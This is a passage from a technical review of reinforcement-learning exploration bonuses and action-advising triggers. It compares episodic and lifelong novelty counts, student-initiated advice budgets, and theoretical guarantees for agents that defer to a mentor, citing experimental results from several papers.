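The MultiRoom results come from simple grids with hand-picked features, so Henaff and colleagues checked in 2023 whether the pattern holds for images. To test worlds that change between episodes, they used Habitat, a simulator with photorealistic 3D copies of real indoor spaces. The agents trained on 800 of these spaces with the exploration bonus as their only reward. The researchers then measured how much of the floor area the agents saw during 100 episodes in spaces they had never entered. Agents trained with E3B saw much more than those trained with RND or with ICM, which rewards errors in predicting the next state.

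In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the world is the same in every episode, the order reversed, with RND doing well and E3B poorly. This agrees with the experiment in which the agent from *Never Give Up* scored much lower on that game without its lifelong factor. Episodic bonuses don't always fail there, though, since Stanton and Clune's curiosity grid scored 3,500 using exact positions from the game's memory.

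These two comparisons isolate the effect of memory length less well than the one in MultiRoom, because E3B and RND also differ in many other ways. Both comparisons also used only three runs per method. But a preference for one of the methods can't explain why each won in the setting where the criterion predicts it should.

### Why multiplying works better than adding

Combining the two bonuses is an obvious compromise when a designer does not know how much the maps have in common. Henaff and colleagues multiplied the first-visit bonus by 1/√N and repeated their earlier tests.

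| Task | Maps | Feature counted | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | Endless | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | One | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom | Endless | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom | Endless | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The product did well in all four cases. In Corridors, walking any corridor gives the maximum episodic bonus, so the lifelong factor determines which one the agent tries next. In MultiRoom with positions, the researchers argue that the lifelong factor falls evenly if the starting points are spread over the whole map. It then shrinks the episodic bonus by about the same proportion everywhere. This does little harm because the program divides the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation. If the agent always started in the same corner, the lifelong factor would fall faster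 near that corner, and the argument would be weaker.

The product also worked fairly well with images. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, E3B multiplied by RND performed nearly as well as RND alone. On Habitat, it performed better than RND alone but worse than E3B alone.

The researchers combined E3B with the lifelong parts of RND, NovelD and AGAC on the 16 MiniHack tasks, both by multiplying and by adding. Multiplying E3B by the lifelong part of RND or NovelD gave meaningfully better results than E3B alone, with statistically significant differences in the median and in the average of the middle half of the scores. None of the sums was meaningfully better than E3B alone.

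They attribute this to scale. A lifelong bonus shrinks throughout training, while an episodic one recovers at every reset and soon dominates their sum. For example, two squares that the agent has not yet entered this episode might have lifelong counts of 10,000 and 100. If the episodic bonus for a first visit is 1 and the lifelong bonus is 1/√N, adding them gives nearly equal totals of 1.01 and 1.10. Multiplying them gives 0.01 and 0.10, so the bonus for the less familiar square is ten times as large.

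Giving the lifelong part a larger weight helps only at some stages of training. With a weight of 100, the sums become 2 and 11. But early in training, the agent would earn 101 for entering a square for the first time ever and still earn 71 for entering it again immediately, so the episodic part would do little to stop it from pacing back and forth. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 100,000.

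The factor 1/√N can shrink the episodic bonus for a familiar place, unlike the lifelong factor in *Never Give Up*, which never falls below 1. In the building example, the product gives the unopened cupboard 1 and the familiar corridor 0.01, which fits what the agent knows about an unchanging building. But it gives the newly found room zero because the agent has already been there today.

Henaff and colleagues also tried combining the nearest-neighbour bonus from *Never Give Up*, as the episodic part, with NovelD's lifelong part. This combination did better than no bonus but considerably worse than the versions with E3B. They suggest that one large but irrelevant dimension of the embedding can dominate ordinary distance, whereas E3B rescales each direction. They note that Wang and colleagues also found that the nearest-neighbour bonus worked poorly on MiniGrid.

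### A visit helps only if the agent remembers it

On a new map, an agent must remember what it has learned since the reset. An episodic count goes up after every visit, whether or not the agent remembers what it learned. The invisible-path game in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* is an example of this setting. It is a contextual MDP because each episode has a new path.

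A fall shows the agent where the path does not go, but this information is useful only for the rest of that episode. The program computes the bonus without access to the agent's memory, so a fall adds to the episodic count in the same way for every network. However, the bonus raised success much more for some networks than for others.

In another of the paper's tasks, the agent has to look at an object near the start and later choose the matching one at a distant junction. With a narrow field of view, three of the five memory networks scored about 0.50 without a bonus, no better than chance. With E3B they scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The task required remembering only one fact, and all three could do so once the bonus led them to go and look at the object. In a third task, the agent watches a sequence of ten symbols and repeats it backwards. Its actions can't reveal anything beyond the fixed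 sequence, and no bonus changed success by more than 0.08.

The researchers also added a small penalty, 1/128 of the reward for success, for each step off the invisible path. A perfect run would never incur it. Without a bonus, every network ended with a success rate of zero, because the agents stayed on squares already known to be safe until time ran out and so learned nothing about that episode's path. Adding either E3B or NovelD brought the networks with a good memory back to about the scores they reached with a bonus and no penalty, although NovelD's bonus averaged only 0.3 times the penalty.

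### How much the past is worth today

An exploration bonus can work well without measuring what the agent doesn't know. On a single MultiRoom map, an agent trained with the episodic bonus scored 0.83, even though an agent has little left to learn about a map after practising on it for millions of steps. The bonus can even rise as the agent becomes more skilled. When Henaff and colleagues tracked E3B's bonus during training, the bonus first fell as the embedding settled, then rose as the agent learned to collect more of it. It fell again once the agent found the task's reward.

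A simple model, offered here as an illustration and not taken from any of these papers, shows what a measure of ignorance would need. Each time the agent visits a place, it takes a reading equal to

m + u + noise

The part m is the same in all episodes. The part u is drawn anew for each episode, with mean zero and variance t², and stays fixed until the reset. For a corridor floor, m could be how slippery it usually is and u how much the current episode differs from that. The noise is different for every reading and has variance s². m, u and the noise are independent and normally distributed.

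Let v be the variance that remains on m after all past episodes. Before the first visit today, the agent's uncertainty about today's value, m + u, has variance v + t². Independent pieces of evidence add up when each is expressed as one over its variance, and each reading contributes 1/s². After n visits in this episode, the remaining variance is therefore

1 / ( 1/(v + t²) + n/s² )

The table assumes s² = 1 and 10,000 past episodes with one visit each. Every past reading differed from m by that episode's u plus noise, so v = (t² + 1)/10,000. The last column shows how many readings from today would be as informative as all the past episodes together.

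| t² | Variance before any visit today | After one visit | After nine visits | Worth of the past, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0093 | 99 |
| 1 | 1.0002 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 100 | 100.01 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

In every row, the lifelong count before the first visit is 10,000 and the episodic count is zero, yet the variance in the last row is a million times that in the first. The rows differ in t², which neither count reflects.

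The formula also shows how the two counts are related. It can be written as

remaining variance = s² / (Ne + h), where h = s²/(v + t²)

and h is the worth of the past in the last column. If nothing changes between episodes, h equals the number of past visits, so Ne + h is the lifelong count. If everything changes, h is close to zero and only the episodic count matters. In between, h can never exceed s²/t², however long the agent trains. With t² = 1, a million more episodes would still leave the past worth only one reading.

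When each state has its own coordinate, E3B's bonus of 1/(Ne + λ) has the same form, with λ in place of h. Setting λ to 0.1 treats the past as worth a tenth of a reading, in every place and at every stage of training. This is reasonable for the position of the goal when there is an endless supply of maps. For a corridor that never changes, the bonus is 10 before the first visit of the day, when the true variance is 0.0001. An exploring agent can tolerate this error because it only makes the agent walk down the corridor once more.

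The lifelong count can mislead in the other direction. As with the wet floors in the building example, fifty visits to a newly found room on one day contain only one draw of u. With t² = 1, the agent's variance after those visits is about 0.02 for today's value but 1.02 for m. Before the first visit tomorrow, its variance for tomorrow's value is 2.02, although the lifelong count is still fifty.

To use the formula, the agent has to know t², which it can learn only by comparing episodes. Within one episode u never changes, so even with a thousand readings the agent can estimate only the sum m + u, not how much of it will change in the next episode. If the agent visits once per episode, its readings have variance t² + s² across episodes. To separate the changes between episodes from the noise, it also needs some episodes with at least two visits, because the difference between two readings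 in the same episode has variance 2s², whatever u is.

The number of episodes limits how well the agent can estimate t². A variance estimated from K independent readings, one per episode, has a typical relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 1.4% for 10,000 episodes and 50% for nine. An agent that erased everything at each reset could not estimate t², so it could not tell whether its episodic count was the right one to use.

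## Advice novelty: a student that decides when to ask a teacher

An agent can fill a gap in its knowledge by exploring or by asking. In action advising, a learning agent (the student) can ask a competent agent or person (the teacher) what to do in its current state. The teacher answers with one action, and the student takes it. Because the teacher's time and attention are limited, the student can ask only a fixed number of questions over all of training, called its budget.

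Torrey and Taylor introduced this budget in a scheme where the teacher watched the student constantly and decided when to step in. Later methods leave the decision to the student, which therefore needs a trigger for asking. The advice is meant to speed up learning rather than prevent accidents, and researchers measure progress with advice switched off.

### Asking less as visits add up

The simplest trigger uses the lifelong count. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set the student's chance of asking in a state to

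(1 + v)^(−√n)

where n is the number of times the student has visited the state in all of training and v controls how fast the chance falls. With v = 0.5, the value in their experiments, the chance is 1 before the first visit, 0.67 after one visit, 0.13 after 25 and 0.017 after 100. Added up over an unlimited number of visits, these chances come to about 13. A student that could always reach a teacher would therefore ask about 13 questions per state and then practically stop.

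They tested the rule in simulated robot soccer, where three agents learned to score against a skilled goalkeeper and could advise one another. An agent was more likely to answer a question about a state it had visited often. After about 4,000 episodes, the agents scored in a significantly larger share of test episodes than agents without advice, and they finished training with part of their 1,000 questions unused.

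The experiments also used an episodic rule, which let an agent ask about the same state only once per episode. The episodic record prevents the agent from asking again a few steps later, when it would probably get the same answer. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the number of visits is a "very coarse estimation of the policy quality".

Exact counts fail when states seldom repeat, a problem that also arises in exploration. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) therefore replaces the count with the error of random network distillation (RND). Every observation that trains the agent's policy also trains the RND copier, so this measure is lifelong too. An agent asks for advice when its RND error for a state is above 10, and another agent may answer if its own error for that state is below 3.

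Advice produced modest gains. In one test, three agents that had each practised on different layouts had to cover three landmarks on a grid. A budget of 5,000 questions raised their final score from 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect play. Budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and unlimited questions gave identical results, because the agents stopped asking before they reached 10,000.

### Counting answers instead of visits

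Both triggers assume that a student needs less advice in a state the more often it has been there. That is reasonable if the teacher was available during those visits. But a student that trained alone may have visited the same states thousands of times and settled on a poor policy for them.

Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, keep RND but train the copier only on states in which the student received advice. They call the resulting measure advice novelty. At each step, the program does the following:

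1. If the student has questions left, the program computes the RND error for the current state.
2. It divides the error by a threshold η and caps the result at 1. This is the probability of asking.
3. It draws a random number to decide whether the student asks. If so, the student takes the teacher's action, the program trains the copier once on this state, and the budget falls by one.
4. If the student does not ask, it acts on its own policy and the copier stays as it was.
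5. In both cases, the student stores what happened and learns from it in the usual way.

With η = 0.001, an error of 0.0005 gives a 50% chance of asking, and one of 0.00002 gives a 2% chance. The error works like a lifelong count of the teacher's answers, so a state that the student has visited 10,000 times without advice can score as high as one it has never seen.

The copier trains on one state at a time, in the order the advice arrives. The researchers chose this deliberately so that the error would rise again for states the student has not asked about recently. They want the student to ask again from time to time, because following a piece of advice once does not guarantee that the student's policy absorbs it. In their tests the number of questions occasionally peaked, which they attribute to this effect. The effect is similar to RECODE's fading counters, but here the fading is a by-product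 of how the copier learns, and no setting controls its speed directly.

### The teacher who arrived late

The main test uses a 9-by-9 grid with pits. The student always starts in the same corner and has 50 steps to reach the goal, the only source of reward. The game sometimes replaces the student's action with a random one. The teacher always follows the shortest path.

Ilhan and colleagues trained each student for 100,000 steps and compared several rules for asking. One student used state novelty, measured by RND trained on everything the student learns from. Another used uncertainty, measured from adjustable noise in the student's network. Two simpler rules were to ask at every step until the budget runs out, called early advising, and to ask at random on half of all steps.

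With the teacher present from the start and a budget of 5,000 questions, every rule for when to ask worked reasonably well except asking at random, which was no better than never asking. Reaching the goal takes a long run of good moves, and a student that follows the teacher on only about half of its steps rarely completes one.

In the second scenario, the teacher joined at step 25,000. The students that relied on state novelty or uncertainty failed to learn from the teacher. The advice-novelty student learned with budgets of both 5,000 and 50,000 questions.

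Under the 2017 formula, a high visit count can almost entirely stop the student from asking the teacher. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so by step 25,000 the student has started at least 500 of them and has been on its starting square at least 500 times. With v = 0.5, its chance of asking there is about 0.0001 per visit. Over all later visits, however long training continues, these chances add up to about 0.014, so the student would almost certainly never ask about the first move of its route.

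The lifelong count correctly measures the student's exposure to the square. After 500 visits, the student may know well where each move leads. But it needs to know which move is best, and that depends on what it does afterwards. If it has taken the right first step a hundred times and then fallen into a pit through a later mistake each time, it has never seen that step followed by good play. Counting each action separately would not solve this, since the count for the right first step would also be high.

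### What an episodic trigger would have done

A student that asked whenever its episodic count was zero would have consulted the teacher even though the teacher arrived late. Every reset makes the starting square new again, so the student would have asked at the start of the first episode after the teacher arrived, then again on each new square along the route.

However, it would have had no signal for when to stop asking. Suppose the teacher's route has 20 squares. A student following the route enters a new square on nearly every step, so it asks about 20 questions per episode. A budget of 5,000 questions lasts about 250 episodes, or 5,000 steps. This is almost the same as early advising from the moment the teacher arrives, and it may well be enough to learn the route. With a budget of 50,000, though, the student would follow the teacher for most of the remaining 75,000 steps. In the tests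 with the teacher present from the start, early advising with 50,000 questions caused performance to collapse because the student hardly ever tried its own policy.

The table compares four possible counts for the starting square. It assumes that the student asks when the count is low.

| What the student counts there | Count when the teacher arrives | Count at the next reset after 100 answers there | Behaviour |
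|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in all of training | 500 or more | 600 or more | Almost never asks |
| Visits in the current episode | 0 | 0 | Asks in every episode |
| Answers in all of training | 0 | 100 | Asks often at first, then seldom |
| Answers in the current episode | 0 | 0 | Asks in every episode |

The designer therefore chooses separately which event to count and over what period. For this grid, the lifelong count of answers is the best of the four because the map and the teacher's policy stay the same, so the teacher's answer for a given cell never changes. If each episode had a new map, an answer from an earlier episode might be useless, and an episodic count of answers would make more sense. A lifelong count of visits would still be a poor choice if the student made those visits without a teacher.

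### Five small games with the teacher present

Ilhan and colleagues also tested their students on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Each student trained for 1.5 million steps and could ask up to 50,000 or 250,000 questions. The teachers were separate agents that had already trained for 3 million steps and were available from the start. The table gives the difference from early advising, averaged over the five games. The last two columns use the average score over all of training, which rewards fast learning.

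| Rule for asking | Final score, 50,000 questions | Final score, 250,000 | Whole of training, 50,000 | Whole of training, 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | −35.0% | −33.0% | −42.4% | −29.9% |
| Random | +5.6% | +15.9% | +13.9% | +37.0% |
| Uncertainty | +9.7% | +12.1% | +17.0% | +40.1% |
| State novelty | +17.0% | +10.8% | +22.5% | +26.5% |
| Advice novelty | +20.3% | +17.1% | +23.3% | +31.4% |

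Advice novelty has the highest average final score at both budgets, but the evidence that it beats state novelty is weaker than the averages suggest. The paper compares the two 20 times, across five games, two budgets and two ways of scoring. Only one difference was statistically significant, the final score on *Breakout* with 250,000 questions (98.6 against 89.0). This is not surprising, because the two measures should differ most when the student has visited many states without advice, and here the teacher was available throughout.

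Advice novelty also lost some comparisons. With 50,000 questions on *Space Invaders*, its final score was 126.1, slightly below early advising's 127.5. With 250,000 questions, it had the best final score on only one of the five games, although no other method's final score was significantly higher. Over the whole of training, it performed significantly worse than random asking on *Breakout*, *Freeway* and *Space Invaders*, and significantly worse than uncertainty-based asking on *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*.

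Too much advice caused much of the trouble. When the advice budget rose from 50,000 to 250,000, the advice-novelty student's average score over training fell on all five games. On *Space Invaders* it dropped by about 17%, to slightly below the average of a student that never asked. The advice was no worse, but a student following the teacher does not see the consequences of its own choices, so its mistakes go uncorrected for longer. Random asking suffers less from a large budget because the student still chooses its own actions on about half the steps.

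The researchers had tuned the thresholds for the smaller budget, and none of the students considered how many questions it had left. A count of answers can show where advice would be new, but not how much advice a student can use before it needs to practice on its own.

### Advice that the student does not need

Advice novelty ignores everything the student learns by itself. Suppose the late teacher joins after the student has found the shortest path. The copier has never trained on any of the squares, so the student uses its budget on questions it could answer itself. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) make this objection to novelty triggers in general, including advice novelty, in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also object to triggers based on the student's uncertainty, because flaws in the student's network can distort the estimate.

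Their alternative compares the features of the current state with the average features of all the states the student has experienced. A separate network, trained on the student's own transitions, extracts the features. They report faster learning than with earlier methods of both kinds. But because the method still compares the current state with the student's own past states, it may not help a student that has practised the wrong thing for a long time.

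Counting visits assumes that the student learns from every visit, and counting answers assumes that it learns only from advice. Both assumptions can be wrong for a particular student. A follow-up paper, *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), comes closer to checking what the advice has taught. Its method trains a separate network to imitate the teacher's answers, and the student asks the teacher where this network is uncertain. Where the network is confident, the student can sometimes use the predicted answer without using up a question.

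They tested this on five Atari games with 25,000 questions in 5 million steps. On *Seaquest*, the student scored 8,614, against 6,538 with early advising and 4,496 without advice. Most of the gain came from reusing predicted answers. A version that reused them in the same way but asked all its questions at the start scored 8,083. On four of the five games, these two versions differed by no more than the variation between runs, so choosing when to ask added little in most games.

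Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, argue that novelty and uncertainty are the wrong basis for deciding when to ask. A student in a completely new state needs no advice if every plausible estimate favours the same action, but even in a familiar state a small doubt can matter a great deal if it is about which action is best. Their program predicts what the adviser might answer, estimates how much each answer would improve the outcome, and asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

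The adviser was a small language model, and the tasks were simple grid worlds with written instructions. In one task, a student that never asked earned an average return of 0.093. One that asked at every step made about 3,400 calls and earned 0.056, because the adviser often recommended poor actions. A student that asked when it was uncertain made 557 calls and earned 0.087. A student using the new rule made 75 calls and earned 0.122. In a second task, no rule for asking did better than never asking.

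But the new rule was no better than a student that made the same number of calls as early as possible. As with the imitation network, limiting and using advice well mattered more than timing each question well. The case of the poor adviser also shows that advice novelty can measure a student's knowledge only if the teacher is competent, because the count of answers rises whether they are right or wrong.

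### Thresholds that follow the recent past

Every trigger also needs a threshold, and the right value is hard to know in advance. Ilhan and colleagues set the advice-novelty threshold separately for each MinAtar game, from 0.001 for *Asterix* to 0.05 for *Freeway* and *Seaquest*. A designer has to run trials on the task beforehand to find these values, and that may not be possible.

One solution is to compare the current value with the student's past values. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets its threshold from a record of the student's earlier uncertainties, and Wei and colleagues use a percentile of the values in a fixed-length queue. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated car that learns to cross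 junctions without traffic lights.

The car's network has several output heads, each trained on a different part of the stored experience. The car measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the heads disagree about how badly things could go. The spread among the worst outcomes predicted for the chosen action measures risk that more training would not remove, such as another car hidden behind a building. The car asks for advice when either measure exceeds a set percentile of its recent values, which are kept in a rolling buffer.

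The car's teacher is a rule-based driver with access to every vehicle's position. Once the car asks, it follows the teacher for several steps, then has to drive alone for several more before it can ask again. The table shows how often the car crossed unfamiliar junctions successfully. The budget is the share of training during which the car could receive advice.

| Advice during training | Success, dense traffic | Success, densest traffic |
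|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step at a time, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps with the teacher, five alone, 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Five steps with the teacher, five alone, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps with the teacher, five alone, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |

Advice for single steps brought no clear benefit, as with random asking on the grid, whereas advice for five steps in a row shows the car a complete manoeuvre. The car did worse with the largest advice budget than with no advice. The gain from the best setting is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and the study does not compare its trigger with random or early asking under the same schedule. The rolling thresholds may therefore have contributed little.

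A rolling buffer measures novelty relative to recent experience without using counts. Like the window in Agent57's bandit, it is neither episodic nor lifelong. It lets the threshold adapt as the student learns, but exceeding the threshold then no longer indicates a fixed level of uncertainty. If the threshold is the 90th percentile, most new values are lower than those in the buffer while uncertainty is falling, so the car asks on fewer than 10% of the steps when it is free to ask. Once uncertainty levels off, each measure exceeds its threshold about 10% of the time, whether the car has become an expert or has stopped improving. During a long stretch of confusing traffic, high values fill the buffer and raise the threshold, so the car asks less often than the danger warrants.

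With a late teacher, this trigger would at least have produced some questions, because some states always rank among the most uncertain of the recent past. But those might not be the states where the student was wrong. A student that has confidently settled on a bad route could ask about an unusual corner and never about the route's first step.

In a further test after training, Abouelazm and colleagues used a fixed threshold for caution instead of a rolling one. The car braked to a stop whenever its estimate of unavoidable risk exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a separate set of validation drives. The threshold can stay fixed because the network no longer changes. Success rose from 73.5% to 76.1% in dense traffic and from 60.7% to 67.2% in the densest traffic. A long run of dangerous junctions cannot raise a fixed threshold, so the car can brake at every one of them.

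## Mentor queries with mathematical guarantees

An agent that asks its mentor for help at the wrong moments usually just learns more slowly. But when a single mistake could be irreparable, a designer would want proof that the agent will ask before making one, and that it will eventually ask only rarely. Several theoretical papers offer such proofs, each under its own assumptions. In all of them, the agent keeps what it has learned for its whole life.

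### A learner that can answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning. The learner must predict the outputs of an unknown function, given only a class of functions that contains it. At each step, an adversary picks an input, and the learner either predicts the output or outputs "I don't know", in which case it is shown the correct output, possibly with noise. A run fails if any prediction misses by more than ε. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay within a fixed limit, however long the run lasts.

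If there is no noise and the number of inputs is finite, the learner can simply memorise each output it sees. It then says "I don't know" at most once per input. With noise, it has to count. To learn how often a biased coin lands heads, it says "I don't know" and watches the toss until it has seen

(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

tosses. After that, it always answers with the average. This is the margin-of-error formula solved for n. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 185 tosses. For several coins, it keeps a separate counter for each and divides δ among them, so with 100 coins it needs 415 tosses of each.

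These counters increase only when the learner reports that it does not know and then observes a result, so they count the answers it has received over its lifetime. Advice novelty estimates this kind of count, but without a comparable guarantee.

### Wiping the counter

Suppose a robot must estimate how often a sticky door opens at the first push. The true frequency never changes, and the robot pushes the door 20 times per episode. With a counter that persists across episodes, it outputs "I don't know" 185 times and starts giving estimates in the tenth episode. If each reset cleared the counter, the count would never pass 20, so the robot would output "I don't know" at every push, or 20,000 times in 1,000 episodes.

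Longer episodes would not restore the guarantee if the robot still cleared its counter after each one. With 200 pushes per episode, the forgetful robot could answer on the last 15, but it would still say "I don't know" 185 times in every episode, so the total would have no limit. The limit on failure would also break, because the robot would make a new estimate in each episode. For a door that opens half the time, an estimate from 185 pushes has about a 0.5% chance of being off by more than 0.1, so over 1,000 episodes at least one such error is almost certain.

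In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent crosses a network in each episode by one of three paths. Each edge is labelled with three numbers that the agent knows, and the edge's cost is a weighted sum of them with fixed, unknown weights. After taking the middle path once, the agent knows that an edge labelled [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one labelled [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An edge labelled [0, 1, 1] must therefore cost 2, although the agent has never crossed it. The agent can't work out the cost of [0, 0, 1], so it provisionally assumes that this edge costs 0 and tries the top path in the second episode. That path has the lowest cost of the three, 12, while the middle path costs 13. An agent that forgot the costs after each episode and started the same way would take the middle path every time.

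The edge labelled [0, 1, 1] has a lifelong and an episodic count of zero, yet the agent knows its cost. A learner that can generalise may therefore need far fewer questions than one that relies on counts. In another of the paper's examples, one customer of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorises the outcome for each group may have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times. But there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so a learner that rules out at least one pair with each answer has to say it at most 89 times.

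For some classes of functions, a learner that guesses when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner, which never guesses, may need a number of "I don't know" replies that grows like 2^(n/2), or about a million at n = 40. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a compromise in which the learner can abstain but may also make a limited number of mistakes.

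### Planning for the worst credible world

KWIK assumes a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow what happens next to depend on the agent's entire history. Their agent starts with a finite or infinite list of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Each model has a weight that represents how credible the agent finds it. After each step, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These weights are the posterior. The agent keeps a second posterior over models of its mentor and updates it only when the mentor acts.

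A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent selects world-models from most to least credible until their combined weight exceeds β. The pessimistic value of a policy is the lowest value that any of these models predicts for it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent prefers the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

For example, suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A shortcut has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under these models, respectively, and the usual route has a value of 0.5 under all three. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models, so the shortcut's pessimistic value is 0.8 and the agent takes it. With β = 0.98, the agent considers all three, so the shortcut's pessimistic value is 0 and the agent takes the usual route.

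A pessimist seldom tries anything new, so it needs a mentor to learn from. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. Y is the highest pessimistic value of any policy, and Z is a positive random number, for instance between 0 and 2. The agent defers if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

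If X is 0.8, Y is 0.5 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of deferring is 15%. If the gap between X and Y narrows to 0.02, the chance falls to 1%. This trigger depends on how much the mentor might add, so an agent in a place it has never visited won't defer if all its credible models predict that it will do at least as well as the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of deferring approaches zero over time and that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. It can even do better. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. The proof shows only the long-run trend and doesn't limit the number of questions. It also relies on the posterior lasting, because restoring the initial weights at every reset would also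 restore the initial chance of deferring.

### Events without precedent

The same paper proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers do not know what the event is.

The proof imagines a twin of the true world that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, the twin predicts everything as well as the true world-model does, so the ratio c between their weights stays the same. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent considers, and any action that would cause the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or, if every option is worth zero, defers to the mentor. If w is the true model's initial weight, the chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

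1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

With c = 0.1 and w = 0.01, β has to be 0.99995 for this guarantee to reach 95%. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period before the agent takes over can raise the true model's weight.

A precedent holds for the agent's whole life. If a robot crosses a courtyard once and still earns a reward, the twin in which crossing ends all reward has predicted wrongly, and its weight drops to zero. The theorem then no longer protects against crossing the courtyard. It can still protect against crossing in frost, a different event, if the robot's observations show the frost. Cohen and Hutter warn that when the world changes, an action the mentor was seen to take in some state may no longer be safe there.

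The theorems assume that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are on the agent's lists, and that the real reward never falls below some positive minimum. The unprecedented event must also be simple enough to compute for its twin to be on the list. The calculations are intractable in general.

### Asking when the nearest answer is too far away

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses distance instead of a posterior over worlds. Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, and the mentor follows a fixed policy. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that chance. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's.

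The central assumption is local generalization. If the agent is at x and copies what the mentor would do at x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption is not enough by itself. The paper constructs a space of many small sections, each with its own right action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. In the worst case, an agent whose questions become rare is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe there, even though the mentor never would. The positive results therefore also require the mentor's policy to meet standard limits on complexity under which ordinary online learning succeeds.

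The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, along with a store of past answers. At each step:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of policies that would have answered differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy in proportion to the weights and notes which action this policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks, does what the mentor says and stores the input with the answer.
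4. If the distance is within the threshold, it takes the proposed action without asking.

Suppose the inputs are positions along a line, the threshold is 0.05, and the store contains "go" at 0.30 and "stop" at 0.40. At 0.33, the agent can follow a proposal to go, because the nearest "go" is 0.03 away. At 0.38, the stored "stop" is 0.02 away, but the agent would have to ask before going because the nearest "go" is 0.08 away.

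The threshold limits how bad a wrong action can be, since the mentor chose the same action somewhere nearby. The weights limit how often the agent is wrong. They also help limit the number of questions, because a wrong proposal can make the agent ask again at a place where it already has an answer.

### One life without resets

In the first paper, the score compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't penalize the agent for having reached a worse situation. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead compare the total rewards that the agent and the mentor earn from the same starting point, each on its own path. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which. An agent stuck in Hell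 keeps falling further behind the mentor under this measure.

The query rule is almost the same. The table shows how the thresholds and the proven limits depend on T. It omits constants, logarithms, and factors for policy complexity and input spread.

| | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Distance above which the agent asks | T^(−2/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(n+1)) |
| Expected number of questions | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
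| Regret in the chance of avoiding catastrophe | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| Regret in total reward | Not covered | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

In both algorithms, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approaches zero as T grows, and so does the regret over catastrophes. In the 2025 algorithm, the average reward per step also catches up with the mentor's. Two earlier proofs covered agents that receive outside help in irreversible worlds, but only worlds with a finite number of states, where an agent with enough time can ask about every state.

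Progress is slow when inputs have many dimensions. Over a million steps, the 2025 algorithm's random questions alone take up 3.2% of the steps with one dimension, 10% with two and 53% with ten. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when the number of dimensions is large and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs full observation of the state and exact distances, which amount to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

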